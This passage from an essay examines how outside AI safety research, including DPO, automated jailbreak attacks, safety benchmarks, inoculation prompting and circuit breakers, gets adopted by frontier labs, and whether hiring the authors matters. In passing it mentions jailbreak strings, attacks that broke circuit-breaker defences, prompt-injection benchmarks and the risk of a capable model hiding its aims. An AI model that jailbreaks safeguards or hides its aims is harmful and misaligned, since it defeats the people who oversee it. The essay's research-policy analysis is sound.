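The authors talked to people in industry. In June 2024, Sharma and Rafael Rafailov were the guests at a venture capital firm's event for AI authors, founders and practitioners (Basta, Abram and Kaufmann, 2024, *New ideas in AI*). Meta published its Llama 3 report the following month, after six rounds of post-training, so the event came too late to have prompted Meta's choice of method, though earlier conversations could still have helped.

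### The attack researchers

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, co-wrote the paper on automated jailbreaks. OpenAI blocked the published strings in July 2023. OpenAI (2024) announced Kolter's appointment to its board more than a year later, on 8 August 2024, so it can't explain the block. OpenAI had also announced its first API model trained with the instruction hierarchy in July 2024, a few weeks before he joined the board.

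Any work OpenAI has done on jailbreaks since then is a less clear case. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, a four-person panel that can halt the release of a new system it finds unsafe. The OpenAI Foundation's notice about a new committee member, Paul Christiano, also names Kolter as chair. Directors don't train models, but Kolter has more power than most employees to make OpenAI take an attack seriously.

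Nicholas Carlini, who led the team that recovered hidden parts of commercial models, worked at Google throughout the events of 2024. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) dates his arrival at Google Brain to 2018. He left for Anthropic in March 2025. Anthropic's models had never had the fault his team found, so the move has no bearing on the fix. He planned to stay for a year, but a 2026 post by Willison cites a report that he attended a meeting with the US Commerce Department alongside Anthropic staff.

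Carlini's reasons for moving to Anthropic support the hiring claim better than his research does. He could have started a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, or looked for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because he expected to have the most influence at a company that trains large models, where he could affect their design before release. But he left Google because its leadership had made it harder to get papers approved. An author who works at one lab may therefore find it harder to reach all the other labs.

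Carlini also mentions that companies employ people to build what the research community knows to be good practice into products. These people could champion a method they did not help invent.

### An adviser's tests at xAI

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI since 2023, for a salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). These terms give him little financial reason to favour xAI, but they don't limit his influence on it. He co-wrote AgentHarm, MASK, WMDP and the virology test, all released after he took the role.

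xAI used seven benchmarks from outside the frontier labs in the Grok 4 card. Hendrycks, an xAI adviser, is an author of four. He had no part in the other three (AgentDojo, Cybench and BioLP-bench), so xAI didn't need an author among its advisers to use an outside test.

Hendrycks's advice may still have affected which tests xAI kept. By the time of the Grok 4.6 card a year later, the company had kept three of his four tests and none of the three by other people. Keeping three of the seven at random would give this result about one time in nine, so it could easily be chance. But MASK was the only outside test that xAI ever made a condition of release. If he made a difference, it was probably to how seriously the company took a test after adopting it.

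WMDP has closer links to xAI than the others. Nathaniel Li, who led the work with Alexander Pan, lists more than 50 authors for it on his publication list. One of them, "J. Ba", is evidently Jimmy Ba, who co-founded xAI in 2023. Pan now works on safety at xAI, though his page doesn't give a starting date. WMDP therefore fits the hiring claim, at least nominally, even though most of its authors had no connection to the company.

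xAI's safety staff has included another of Hendrycks's co-authors, Norman Mu, who worked with him on HarmBench, a test of resistance to jailbreaks. Either Pan or Mu could have argued for the center's tests from inside. People have moved in the other direction too. In June 2026 the center appointed Devin Kim, an early xAI employee who had led work on post-training tools for Grok, as its president, as announced in Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). Any test the center writes from now on can draw on his knowledge of how a lab works.

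StrongREJECT is harder to classify. Sam Toyer, the last of its 11 listed authors, was a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2018 to 2024 and then joined OpenAI's model safety team, according to his page at CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where he studied. OpenAI reported StrongREJECT scores in its o1 system card, also in 2024. Without the month of his move, it is unclear whether he brought the test with him or found it already in use. xAI's adoption of StrongREJECT in 2026 is a somewhat better example of a lab using the test without hiring its author, since Toyer had gone to a competitor.

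### Fellows and mentors

Anthropic's link to inoculation prompting is much tighter than a shared research interest. The paper by Wichers and colleagues has 11 authors:

| Position in October 2025 | Authors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic fellows | Nevan Wichers, Aram Ebtekar |
| Scholars at MATS, the safety fellowship | Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz, Christine Ye, Emil Ryd, Neil Rathi |
| Constellation, a research centre | Henry Sleight |
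| Redwood Research | Alex Mallen |
| Anthropic employees | Fabien Roger, Samuel Marks |

Wichers and colleagues state on Anthropic's research blog that they did the research as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Wichers ran the main experiments, Ebtekar developed the theory, and Ye, Ryd and Rathi built a proof of concept. Roger and Marks advised the project, and Marks helped revise the draft.

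People who didn't work at Anthropic therefore did the experiments. Two of the authors were Anthropic employees, so this still roughly fits the hiring claim, except that Anthropic didn't have to hire the people who did most of the work.

Daniel Tan and his colleagues, who proposed the name, had weaker ties to Anthropic. They had grants from Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Tan was still at the Center on Long-Term Risk that December. But they also thank Samuel Marks for feedback, so at least one Anthropic employee was in touch with both groups. If Anthropic learned anything from Tan's work, it may have been through Marks before the paper came out.

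### Companies that test models

A lab can also get an author's help by paying the author's company. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser, and Anthropic uses the company's prompt-injection benchmark, according to Datadog's speaker profile *Zico Kolter*. Kolter is also a director of OpenAI, and Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Kolter's position at OpenAI doesn't give him one at Anthropic, and Anthropic didn't need to hire anyone from Gray Swan to use the benchmark. Gray Swan still has a commercial reason to explain its tests to a lab's staff and keep the tests up to date, whereas a university group may move on to its next paper. If Anthropic pays Gray Swan for this help, that contract is a tie between the two companies.

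In November 2024, Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI, which helped write both MASK and WMDP (Goldman, 2024, *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*). He was then running the nonprofit that made the tests with Scale, while advising both Scale and a lab that would use them. Li, who worked at the center before moving to Scale, now builds tests of dangerous capabilities there. None of this is improper, but it means that a benchmark with a nonprofit's name on it may reach a lab through commercial contacts.

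### What a later hire can show

Most new AI PhDs go to industry, whether or not a lab has used their work. The share was 70.7 percent in 2022, up from 40.9 percent in 2011, according to a survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*.

"Industry" covers every kind of company, and frontier labs take only some of these graduates. If they took one in five, there would be a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one of a paper's three student authors would join a frontier lab, even if no lab ever used the method. With six, the chance would be 74 percent. Finding one of a paper's authors at a lab a few years later is therefore weak evidence about how the method got there.

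It is more informative when the lab that adopted a method also hired one of its authors. If five labs hired equal shares of those graduates, each student would have a 4 percent chance of joining a given lab, and a paper with three student authors would have about a 12 percent chance of at least one joining it. Meta adopted DPO but hired none of its authors. OpenAI adopted both StrongREJECT and the automated jailbreaks and hired an author from each.

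Even when an author joined a lab that had used their method or suffered from their attack, that history may have led to the hire. The lab already knew the author's work and had good reason to want them. Kolter's appointment looks like an example, since OpenAI's announcement cited his research on automated ways to test how robust models are, which fairly describes the jailbreak paper. Sharma's move fits this explanation less closely. By the time Google DeepMind hired him, DPO had won recognition at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and Meta had used it in Llama 3. He had also been at Google before, which may be enough to explain the move.

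Hendrycks was advising xAI before any of his four tests existed, so the company can't have recruited him because it liked them. Roger and Marks already worked at Anthropic when they co-wrote the inoculation prompting paper, so that paper can't be why Anthropic hired them either.

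## Why some methods travel without their authors

Meta adopted DPO with no known link to its inventors. When Anthropic started using inoculation prompting to train Claude, two of the method's authors already worked there. Sociologists and economists have long asked why some know-how spreads through written descriptions while some spreads only when a person brings it, and one classic study of this is about lasers.

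### What laser builders could not learn from papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces a new kind of gas laser from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to the British laboratories that copied it. The Canadians announced the laser in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found them by asking each laboratory who else was working on the laser, and a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country turned up no others. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

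Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. He gives one reason in a *Physics Today* Q&A. The wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which slows the sudden rush of current that the laser needs. People who had visited a working laboratory built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but those working from a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench and built something that looked like a laser but produced no beam.

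Some builders held details back from competitors, but often they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory shared equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A group that tried to follow the equations found the shape impossible to machine. A British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both succeeded. Collins thinks collaboration could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

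The laser study supports only part of the hiring claim. The know-how moved through personal contact, but only four of the 12 transfers that Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. The rest happened through visits and phone calls, sometimes many. A laboratory needed access to someone who had built the laser, but usually didn't need to employ that person.

Software is easier to copy than a laser, because a developer who runs the DPO inventors' code gets right every detail that the inventors did, including any that nobody has noticed is important. But this advantage shrinks as models grow. In their slides on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert warn that at larger scale "every random problem that can hit will". Their team fixed some failures by changing how the chips communicated and how the software divided the model among them. Such settings depend on a developer's own machines, so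 a paper can't supply them, and its author would have to spend time on those machines to find them.

### How managers and academics rank the channels

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2002), in *Links and Impacts*, studied how university and government research reaches American manufacturers. They used a 1994 survey of the managers who run companies' research laboratories. Nearly 1,500 companies answered, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector, Says Management Science Study* (2002). Walsh (2001), in *Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D*, an earlier talk on the findings, gives the number of observations as 1,267 and ranks the channels by importance:

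1. Publications
2. Informal conversations with academics
3. Conferences
4. Consulting
5. Research contracts
6. Hiring
7. Joint ventures
8. Patents
9. Licences

The survey is decent evidence that companies can manage without hiring, but much weaker evidence that they can manage with only a paper. Hiring's sixth place seems to count against the hiring claim, but the managers were rating each channel in general. A company could learn many small things from papers and still have to hire someone for the one hard thing. Companies also used the channels together. Walsh gives the example of employees who read a paper and then arrange to meet its author. INFORMS describes consulting as about as important as the open channels, but consultants still have a working relationship with the company without being employees, much like Dan Hendrycks in his role at xAI.

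Academics think more knowledge reaches industry through contact than through papers. In *Putting Patents in Context* (Agrawal and Henderson, 2002), engineering professors at MIT estimated that about 18 percent of the knowledge passing to industry went through publications and about 31 percent through consulting and conversation. These estimates probably lean towards contact, because professors know about the companies that called them but not the ones that only read the paper.

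In biotechnology, Lynne Zucker and Michael Darby found that companies gained from working with "star scientists", and argued that this was because the essential know-how wasn't written down. The National Academies' *U.S. Universities and Industrial Innovation* points out that the star had often invented a technology the company also licensed, so some of the apparent benefit of the person may have come from the licence. Similarly, when a lab hires the inventor of a published method, some of the apparent benefit of the hire may come from the method itself.

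A reader's own knowledge also matters. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1990 that a firm's ability to recognise, absorb and use outside work, which they called absorptive capacity, depends on what its staff already know. In *Back to Basics*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2017) ask why firms pay for research at all if scientific knowledge is free to everyone. One answer, based on absorptive capacity, is that the research also teaches a firm's staff to use other people's results.

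Meta was well equipped to understand and use DPO, which replaced one part of a system its engineers already knew well from Llama 2. Walsh found that large firms made the most use of university research, and suggested that smaller ones might lack the resources to take on half-finished projects.

DPO also reached industry unusually fast. Cohen (2008), in *Management of University IP and Social Welfare*, puts the delay between academic research and its effect on industry at 10 to 20 years or more in some cases. Meta's report on Llama 3, which used DPO, came out about 14 months after the DPO paper. For probes, about ten years passed between the academic research and Google's account of building them for Gemini.

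### Seven features to test

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers gathered studies of how new things spread, from farm seed to medicines. He found five attributes that speed adoption. People take up an innovation sooner if they think it is better than what they have, fits what they already do, is simple, can be tried on a small scale, and has results that others can see. Because these are adopters' perceptions, a simple method can still spread slowly if it looks difficult.

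Rogers's attributes, Collins's lasers and the cases of adoption by AI labs together suggest seven features that might let a method into a lab without its author:

1. **The release contains the whole method.** A competent stranger needs nothing that only the authors know.
2. **It fits the existing pipeline.** The lab replaces or adds one part and leaves the rest alone.
3. **A trial is cheap.** One engineer can find out within days whether it works, without asking for a large budget.
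4. **Success shows in a public number.** Colleagues can see the gain on a test they already trust.
5. **Code and data are free.**
6. **It saves money or improves the product.**
7. **Ignoring it is embarrassing or risky.** Rogers's list has no close match for this one.

The table lists scores for the five kinds of method that labs have documented using, and for SLiC-HF and circuit breakers, which no lab has documented using. The scores are rough judgments.

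| Feature | DPO | Public preference data | Attack findings | Benchmarks | Inoculation prompting | SLiC-HF | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole method in the release | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fits the pipeline | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Cheap trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public number | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
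| Free code and data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Saves money or improves product | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Risky to ignore | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Documented use by a frontier lab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with authors on staff | No | No |

Some of these scores need explaining. An attack paper describes the whole attack but not the fix, so a lab can block the published strings in a day and still have years of work ahead. Inoculation prompting gets only "partly" for a public number because its results come from the researchers' own experiments, and no widely used benchmark shows the gain. Benchmarks get only "partly" for being risky to ignore because, although customers can compare scores between companies, xAI dropped AgentDojo after a bad result with no obvious consequences.

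DPO is a good fit for labs that already use RLHF because it uses the same preference pairs. Lambert notes that an ordinary training program already calculates nearly everything the DPO loss needs, and the main addition is the frozen reference model. Developers can halve peak memory by running the reference model over the data beforehand and storing the results. Lambert considers the low cost of experimenting the most important thing about DPO and its relatives. An engineer at a lab who can test an idea in an afternoon doesn't have to persuade anyone first, so the method has less need of a champion.

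### What the features explain and what they don't

The first five features make a method easier to adopt, and the last two give a lab a reason to use it. All five kinds of method in documented use have most of the first five features and at least one of the last two. DPO made training cheaper, while the jailbreak paper didn't improve the product but got the companies into *The New York Times*. So labs will apparently adopt a method that doesn't save money if ignoring it would be bad enough for them.

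Circuit breakers fit this pattern. They were easy to try, but the only effect customers would notice was answers that broke off, and a lab that left them out would get no press coverage for it. The headline result was also in dispute within a month, after Leo Schwinn broke the protected models every time. Andy Zou led both this work and the 2023 jailbreak paper, and by 2024 he had, if anything, a bigger reputation and more contacts. Three companies reacted to his attack within days, but none has documented using his defence. If the author's standing mattered most, the defence should have done at least as well.

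Circuit breakers are a weak example of a method that labs didn't adopt, since a closed lab could be using them without disclosing it. Adopting a defence also takes more work than responding to an attack, because a lab can respond to an attack with a filter but has to retrain a model to install circuit breakers.

SLiC-HF is a bigger problem for the list because it scores almost the same as DPO, yet textbooks mention it only briefly while DPO became widely discussed. DPO's proof and its page of code may have helped, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

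Luck and timing probably mattered a lot. When two methods are nearly as good as each other, the one that attracts a few more users early gets better software and better-tested settings, which makes it easier for the next person to try. By the end of 2023, DPO had Hugging Face's trainer and the settings from Zephyr and Tülu 2, so anyone choosing between DPO and SLiC-HF would have picked DPO, even if SLiC-HF had been slightly better in May. The features may therefore explain why a method of this type spread, but not why DPO spread rather than SLiC-HF.

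Another, more general reason for caution is that seven features, even if each is only present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but the table has only seven columns. A different list of features could fit just as well. Simple methods are also usually easy to describe, cheap to test and quick to code, so the cases can't show which of these features matters.

A fairer test would include the methods that labs didn't adopt. Researchers could take every safety method that outsiders published in a given year, have people score each one for these features without knowing whether labs adopted it, and search the labs' reports two or three years later. If high-scoring methods appeared much more often than low-scoring ones, the features would have predicted adoption. The search would miss adoptions that labs didn't disclose, but it would miss them in both groups.

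### Champions outside the lab

DPO's known champions in 2023, such as Kashif Rasul and Nathan Lambert, worked at Hugging Face or the Allen Institute for AI, not at Meta. So everything in the earlier sections could be true, and DPO could still have spread because knowledgeable people outside Meta promoted it.

Collins found a similar arrangement in Britain. A government laboratory that he calls Grimbledon was well ahead of the universities, so they went to it for help. The universities were wary of one another because each feared that a rival would take its ideas and move faster, but Grimbledon did not have this worry. Hugging Face wants people to use its software, and the Allen Institute is a nonprofit that publishes its training recipes, so both have even less reason to be secretive.

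Grimbledon had time to help only a limited number of visitors, and it became less accessible as enquiries piled up. One of the laser's Canadian inventors told Collins that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and that requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his own development work for that whole year. With a software library, thousands of people can find the answer to the same question at once. This is probably the main reason intermediaries matter more in AI than in laser physics.

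Even an intermediary may need an inventor's help. Scott Geng worked on the delta learning hypothesis as research and then co-wrote the account of how it went into Olmo 3. In his research version, he replaced a pool of 22 strong models and a GPT-4o judge with two small models, and assumed that the bigger one gave the better answer. The final Olmo 3 recipe was more complicated, combining pairs of that kind with pairs picked by a judge. For the judged pairs, the team made sure that the pool included weak models and used the answer the judge rated worst as the rejected one. Geng and Lambert explain that researchers study preference tuning by itself, whereas in a real project it is one of many stages, and other people are changing the rest at the same time. Someone who understood the idea would be useful there, though the SmolLM3 team settled on much the same data without him.

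Another version of the argument says the champion was an ordinary engineer inside the lab who had read the paper. That must be true of Meta, since somebody there had to suggest DPO, but it must also be true of every method that any lab has adopted, so it can't count for or against the hiring claim. It would be more useful to know where that engineer's knowledge came from, and several kinds of evidence could help settle that.

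The best evidence would be the date of Meta's first successful DPO run. If it came before Zephyr's release in October 2023, the Stanford paper was enough. If Meta's engineers tried DPO in the summer of 2023, failed, and returned to it after Zephyr, then the intermediaries supplied something essential. Collins learned a good deal from laboratories that had tried and failed, but AI labs almost never publish their failures.

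Settings and code can also help show whether a lab copied an existing implementation. Meta's learning rate was 20 times Zephyr's, which suggests that Meta's engineers did their own tuning, though they could have started from Zephyr's value. An odd default or bug shared with Hugging Face's library would be good evidence of copying.

Citations are limited evidence of how a method reached a company. *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen, 2012) compared the patents of 676 company laboratories with their managers' survey answers about how they used public research. The patents' citations reflected knowledge gained from publications but missed knowledge gained through consulting and joint projects. Companies cite earlier work in patents partly for legal reasons, so citations in training reports may follow a different pattern. Still, Meta's report cites the DPO paper but would probably not mention any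 informal contact with Stanford.

Intermediaries probably made DPO more attractive to Meta by showing that it worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but it isn't clear that Meta needed them for anything else. Smaller developers clearly relied on intermediaries. *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, reused Olmo 3's settings and Hugging Face's trainer. xAI also relied on an intermediary when it ran Cybench. None of these developers needed the method's inventor, but in each case outsiders had done a lot of work that the inventor's paper didn't contain.

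### What these features leave out

If these features decide which methods spread, a method's importance for safety has surprisingly little effect on whether labs adopt it. Labs will tend to pick up outside work that is quick to try and easy to score, and they could leave a far more valuable method unused because it is slow to try and hard to score.

Layered defences against jailbreaks travel less easily, because an outsider can publish a good classifier but not a year of a company's engineering. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data makes the product less useful to biologists who pay for it. A lab can measure how often a model lies on MASK, but some of the most worrying failures, such as a capable model hiding its aims, have no agreed score because there is no answer key to check against.

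These methods need another route into the lab, and customers are a good one for some of them. A company that lets an AI agent read its email will pay for protection against prompt injection, because it would bear the loss itself. Customers will push much less for methods that prevent rare disasters, because a catastrophe would harm everybody, and one customer who pays extra to make it slightly less likely gets almost none of the benefit.

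Regulators can require what customers won't pay for, but they need something to check, so they tend to favor whatever is easy to measure. The same seems to have happened with xAI's own rule on MASK. A regulator could instead require a process, such as outside review before release, but the results would then depend a good deal on the reviewers.

Hiring is the only way a method can enter a lab without a score to show its benefit or a customer who wants it. An employee can argue for years for a method whose benefit nobody can yet measure. Chris Olah continued his interpretability work at three companies, and it's hard to imagine it getting the same support at any of them from papers alone. Marschke, an economist who studied university research and industry, wrote that people in his field suspect firms can get some kinds of important knowledge only through sustained, close contact. If that is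 right, the methods that most need an advocate inside a lab are also the least visible in the public record, because they produce few numbers to put in a model card.

Rewarding adoption also poses a risk to outside research, because the field will produce more benchmarks and small training tricks and fewer projects that take ten years. Universities are among the few places where researchers can work on one project for that long.

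### Advice to outside researchers

*Ten people on the inside* and Neel Nanda urge outsiders to work on methods that a lab's own safety staff can use. Nicholas Carlini and the researcher who wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* chose to work inside a lab instead.

These people disagree less than it seems. They all expect someone at the lab to do the last part of the work, but they differ on whether usable ideas are scarcer than insiders with the time and standing to use them. At Google, where Nanda's team can write the code itself, another good method that outsiders can hand over could help a lot. At a company with hardly any safety staff, such a method may go unread, and one more person inside would probably do more good. This may be why xAI's best-documented borrowings from outsiders are benchmarks, which require less work from a lab's staff than any other kind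 of outside work.

The number of labs a researcher can reach also matters. Suppose an insider gets four in ten of her methods used at her own lab, and an outsider gets one in ten used at each of five labs. Then the insider averages 0.4 adoptions per method and the outsider 0.5. These figures are invented, but they show that an outsider can have a much lower success rate at every lab and still average as many adoptions per method or more. The comparison changes if one lab is far ahead of the rest, or if the insider is free to publish.

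These cases suggest that researchers who stay outside the labs should release their methods in software that labs already use, because few engineers will rebuild an experiment from a description. It also helps to demonstrate the method on a current model, as Zephyr did for DPO. An outsider who can't afford this could look for a partner who can, such as the Allen Institute. Since labs worry about false alarms, the paper should also report how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests.

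Researchers should also report what went wrong. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied a Russian measurement that other laboratories took years to repeat, and suggested that a small addition to experimental reports could help others reproduce results. For a training method, the addition could be the number of failed runs and what fixed them. A reader whose first attempt fails would then know whether to give up or try again.

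Anyone proposing a defence should commission a serious attack on it before release. Schwinn's result gave busy engineers a good excuse not to use circuit breakers, and a weaker claim that still held after a month might have helped the method more.
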